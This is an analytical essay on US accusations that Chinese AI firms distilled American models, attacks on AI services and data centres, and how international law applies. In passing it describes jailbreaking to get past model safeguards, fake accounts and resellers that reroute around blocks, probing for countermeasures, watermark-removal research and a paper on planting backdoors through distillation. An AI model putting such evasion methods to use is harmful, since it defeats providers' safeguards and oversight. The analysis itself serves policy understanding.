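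The Chinese accusation came on 29 January from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*, the accusation relied on the security company QAX (Qi An Xin), whose expert Wang Hui told CCTV that all the recorded attack addresses were American. QAX's laboratory, XLab, made that claim only about the password guessing, where half the addresses were VPN exits. CCTV also suggested that the password guessers wanted to learn how DeepSeek worked. This is hard to believe, because a stolen password opens only one customer's account, and anyone could already download DeepSeek's models for free.

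The Star quotes no Chinese official and no one who accuses the US government or an American company. A CCTV post is a much weaker accusation than a formal statement, because a state broadcaster can air a suspicion that a ministry would have to defend.

The same day, Howard Lutnick, then President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that he did not believe DeepSeek's work was "done all above board" and promised new restrictions. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had raised the question of distillation on television the day before.

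### The White House memorandum of April 2026

The American complaint became policy on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its central allegation, that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". ("Frontier" systems are the most capable ones of their day.) The campaigns allegedly combined proxy accounts with jailbreaking (wording requests to get around a model's safeguards), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

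That wording leaves open who directed the campaigns, because a company can be based in China without the government backing what it does. News reports were less precise. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) attributed the campaigns to "China-backed actors", and The Next Web wrote that the White House had accused China of theft.

Kratsios referred to information the government held, but as Just Security noted, the public debate still depended on disclosures by the companies whose models had allegedly been copied.

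NSTM-4 committed the administration to tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but it imposed no penalties. The State Department reportedly followed up on 24 April by sending Beijing a formal message and telling American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

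The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had carried out such campaigns, and would create a public list of those responsible. It would allow sanctions but not require them, so the president could use them in bargaining. It would also require officials to document any material help from foreign governments, for which the public evidence is weakest.

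Diplomacy seems to have slowed the response. The memorandum came three weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel had approved more than 100 other Chinese firms at the same time, including the memory-chip maker CXMT, so its decision was probably not a response to distillation alone.

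### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Moonshot had allegedly built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models, so that blocking one would not stop it from collecting their outputs. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the week before the post, and the model rivalled the best American models in performance.

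Several researchers complained that the post did not include the information (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, also thought the dates made the accusation implausible. He said Fable 5 had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model on it and release the result in two weeks. Even counting from Fable's first release in June, the time was short.

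Hancock's objection weakens the claim that Fable explains most of K3's ability. It is less effective against what Kratsios actually wrote, because a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which takes far less time than building a model from scratch. Nathan Lambert also doubts that distillation could account for K3. CNAS used his estimate of the volume of copied tokens to argue that distillation matters a great deal, but he thinks it has become less useful as Chinese models approach the American ones and developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

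Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that the United States might impose sanctions if proof emerged. He also said the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. A watermark here is a statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into its model's text, and traces of it can survive in a model trained on that text. The watermarks would be good evidence if the government published its test and let others repeat it, but they would not show whether the copier used false accounts or collected text that other people had posted online.

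China's embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". On 27 July the commerce ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, as reported in CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). This may well be true, but the comparison is weak because many leading Chinese models are free to download under permissive licences. An American company can usually learn from them without opening false accounts or evading a ban.

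### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work.

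The advisory describes the methods in more detail than the White House had. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They used resellers known in China as "transfer stations", and their software switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They also tested the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. This testing weakens the agencies' own advice to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers.

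For each company it discusses at length, the advisory lists the models copied and the skills sought. These lists are specific, but they are only assertions, and the one for DeepSeek contains a mistake or at least a serious ambiguity. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that, including Claude 3.7 in February and Grok 4 in July. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates that kept the names R1 and V3, but they describe R1 as a model from early 2025.

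Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers free for anyone to download and adapt. A company can learn from that model without disguising itself or breaking any access rule. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek had already warned in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

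The campaigns may have happened despite these errors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts support the accusation against some of the same companies, and the agencies may have classified records that are better than their summary. But the errors are a reason to treat the advisory as a statement of the US position rather than an independent check on the companies' earlier claims.

The advisory's wording on Beijing's role is also cautious, since "awareness" could mean only that officials had read about the distillation in the news. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US view is that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

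China replied the next day through two ministries. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world and accused the United States of a double standard. It also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies, according to the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In these reports, neither ministry addressed the fake accounts that Anthropic had described, which are the strongest part of the American case.

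### What the accusations cost the accused

The three immediate actions in the advisory are all for American AI companies: detect the copying, alter the answers and share information. Two months later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced the measure with the most obvious effect on Chinese developers, a limit on the supply of advanced chips to data centres abroad. Its stated purpose was different from the advisory's. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule aims to stop companies in countries such as China from training models on American chips located elsewhere. It requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

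Ten days later, a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), gave a first indication of the combined effect. An unnamed person told the reporters that Z.AI had missed its November target for a large new model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. If the account of Z.AI is right, it is better evidence that distillation mattered to that company than any count of tokens, because it describes what happened when Z.AI could distill less. But it rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI released a smaller new model, GLM-5.4, the same week.

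### The war with Iran

The disputes with China concern data and traffic, but the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 included physical attacks on data centres. Amazon reported at the start of March that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Fars news agency linked the Bahrain attack to the support such centres give to enemy military and intelligence work.

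A physical attack on a data centre differs from a flood of requests. Fire and water damage can put processors out of use for months, and filtering traffic can't prevent it. Such an attack is also weak evidence of hostility to AI services in particular, because Amazon's data centres also run systems for banks, shops and governments, and an attacker who wanted to hurt any of these would hit the same building.

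Cyber operations are harder to establish than physical strikes. In the main attributions of attacks on AI services, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Hugging Face in 2026, neither side in the war is named as the attacker. A hacktivist group's claim to have taken down a chatbot in those weeks would deserve particular suspicion. By Ookla's measure, Claude had major disruption on 39 of the 90 days in the first quarter of 2026, so a group that claimed an attack on a random day would have had a 43% chance of picking a day with major disruption. To be credible, a claim would need to include something that only the attacker or the provider could know, such as the type of traffic, or to have been preceded by a warning sent before the service failed.

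### State operations

There are three plausible ways to read the record. On the most serious, governments themselves run these attacks or commission them.

The case for this is strongest for distillation. CNAS observes that three competing Chinese companies wanted different skills from Claude but appeared to use similar methods, and it describes their efforts as "possibly coordinated". The Chinese military also benefits. A unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system that uses DeepSeek's model. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and found distillation research from military universities and state institutes. Some of it concerned ways to remove watermarks, and a project on military data security funded one of the papers.

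This evidence shows military interest in distillation, but not that the military ordered the copying of Claude or GPT. Similar methods could come from using the same resellers, who sell the method along with the access. An army can also adopt a good model after its release without having ordered its development. The papers are also less alarming than they sound in summary. In one, researchers at a military unit used GPT-3.5, by then an old model, to teach smaller models to summarise computer code. Cheung presents another as an effort to hide distillation attacks, but its title describes using distillation to plant a backdoor in a model that several parties train together. Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models plays an important role in Chinese AI but "is not decisive", which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' phrase "critical core".

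The case for state involvement is much weaker for denial-of-service attacks. No published evidence shows that any government ordered one against an AI service. In the two best-documented cases, Russia was suspected of the 2023 attack on ChatGPT and the United States of the 2025 attack on DeepSeek. These suspicions were first based on language, targets and internet addresses, and neither has grown stronger since.

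### Commercial espionage that a state tolerates

Another reading, which best fits the facts about distillation, is that companies copy for their own benefit and their government lets them. The Chinese developers compete fiercely, they have less computing power than their American rivals, and copying saves money, so they don't need a government order to do it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records, job advertisements and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. People who feared their government's disapproval would be unlikely to leave so much evidence in public.

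Chinese writers have also discussed the practice openly. One legal scholar quoted by Cheung argued that American companies could not enforce their terms against distillation, and proposed that China let its developers copy foreign models for a fixed fee even if the owners objected. A researcher at Fudan University urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", according to CNAS. One would expect this kind of argument in an industry whose companies make their own choices.

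The word "tolerates" is a problem because China's government can hardly stop a practice that it regards as lawful and that breaks only a foreign company's terms. The US government has not suggested that it would prosecute an American start-up for learning from Qwen. The charge of tolerance becomes more serious if officials receive a specific complaint, with names and account records, and do nothing.

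### Ordinary crime with a political meaning

The floods fit the remaining explanation, that criminals attack for money or attention and others attribute political motives to the attacks. RapperBot's operators rented it to extortionists, and Anonymous Sudan's political attacks also advertised its product.

Both China and the United States had reasons to present these incidents as part of a larger conflict between states. For Chinese state media, an American attack confirmed that DeepSeek had frightened its rivals. In the United States, anger about stolen technology supports restrictions on Chinese companies that some officials already wanted. However, a conflict between states doesn't explain distillation well. Resellers may be criminals, but their biggest customers were well-known companies that had products to improve.

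Better evidence could separate the three explanations, and some of it probably exists already.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| State operation | Orders, contracts or payments from a government body, or tools that only a known state group uses | For floods, nothing. For distillation, military research papers and a claim of official "awareness" |
| Tolerated espionage | Account records that lead to company staff, and officials who ignored a specific complaint | Anthropic's description of its records, and a reported US message to Beijing |
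| Ordinary crime | A rented botnet's customer records, extortion demands, resale of access | The cases against RapperBot's operator and Anonymous Sudan, but no customer who ordered the attack on DeepSeek |

The most useful missing item for the DeepSeek flood is the identity of RapperBot's customer, which payments to the botnet's operators might still reveal.

### How international law treats disruption

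International law mainly governs states, so a traffic flood by a criminal gang is a matter for the police of the countries involved. To hold a state responsible, the victim's government has to show that a state body carried out the attack, or that the attackers acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This rule, from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, is hard to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for all their acts because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" over them. By that standard, the Chinese government's awareness or tacit encouragement of a company's copying would not make the copying an act of the Chinese state.

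If a state ordered a flood of traffic against a foreign chatbot, the attack would probably not count as a use of force. Most governments that have published a view compare a cyber operation's effects with those of conventional weapons, and a day-long ChatGPT outage would not injure anyone. The attack would rarely count as unlawful intervention either, because that requires coercion over something a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. An attack meant to force a government to drop a policy would come closer to unlawful intervention. Anonymous Sudan made a demand of this type in 2023, but it was directed at OpenAI rather than the US government.

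The remaining issue is sovereignty, on which governments disagree. France declared in 2019 that a state breaches French sovereignty if it penetrates French computer systems or produces effects on French territory by digital means. Britain regards sovereignty as a principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the most widely used study of the subject, reports that its experts agreed that physical damage could violate sovereignty and mostly accepted that a lasting loss of function could too, but could not agree about lesser disruption. It therefore leaves unsettled whether a flood of traffic that ends after an hour and damages no machines violates sovereignty.

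A state may also have a duty not to let anyone use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice stated this principle in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, but governments disagree about whether it binds them in cyberspace. If it does, it would apply to a country that knowingly left a botnet's control server running on its territory. The United States would have a good defense against such a complaint over RapperBot, because its investigators shut the botnet down.

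In war, armed forces may attack a civilian building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A data centre that runs a military system may meet the first two conditions, but the harm from losing bank and hospital records on the same machines counts under the third. Lawyers dispute whether temporarily disabling a service is an "attack" under these rules, and many would require at least a lasting loss of function.

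### How it treats espionage

No general rule of international law forbids peacetime espionage. States practise it abroad even though they make it a crime at home, so when another state steals a government's secrets, that government usually prosecutes or expels the people involved, or imposes sanctions.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer, including commercial secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The commitment was political, not a treaty, and it may not cover distillation. Knowingly supporting theft requires more than the awareness that the US agencies allege, and it is uncertain whether answers that a provider sells to the public count as stolen property, even if the buyer lied about their identity. The case would be stronger for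 hidden reasoning that a provider has encrypted, because the provider has taken clear steps to keep it secret.

### Whether AI services are critical infrastructure

Whether a target counts as critical infrastructure matters because UN members have endorsed voluntary rules, drafted in 2015, under which a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical.

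Several governments include the buildings and networks that AI depends on in their definitions of critical infrastructure. Britain added data centres in September 2024. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cloud and data-centre providers, and Australia's law covers data storage and processing. The US list of 16 critical sectors, confirmed in 2024, includes information technology and communications. None of these lists has a separate category for chatbots or AI models, so a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to qualify under a broader one.

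A US memorandum of June 2026 went some way towards special treatment for AI by directing security agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* adds that officials are to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protocols against theft and copying. This gives the companies help without the legal duties that usually come with critical status, such as compulsory reporting. The memorandum also focuses on keeping models secret, and would do less to keep services running for customers who need them during an emergency such as a flood.
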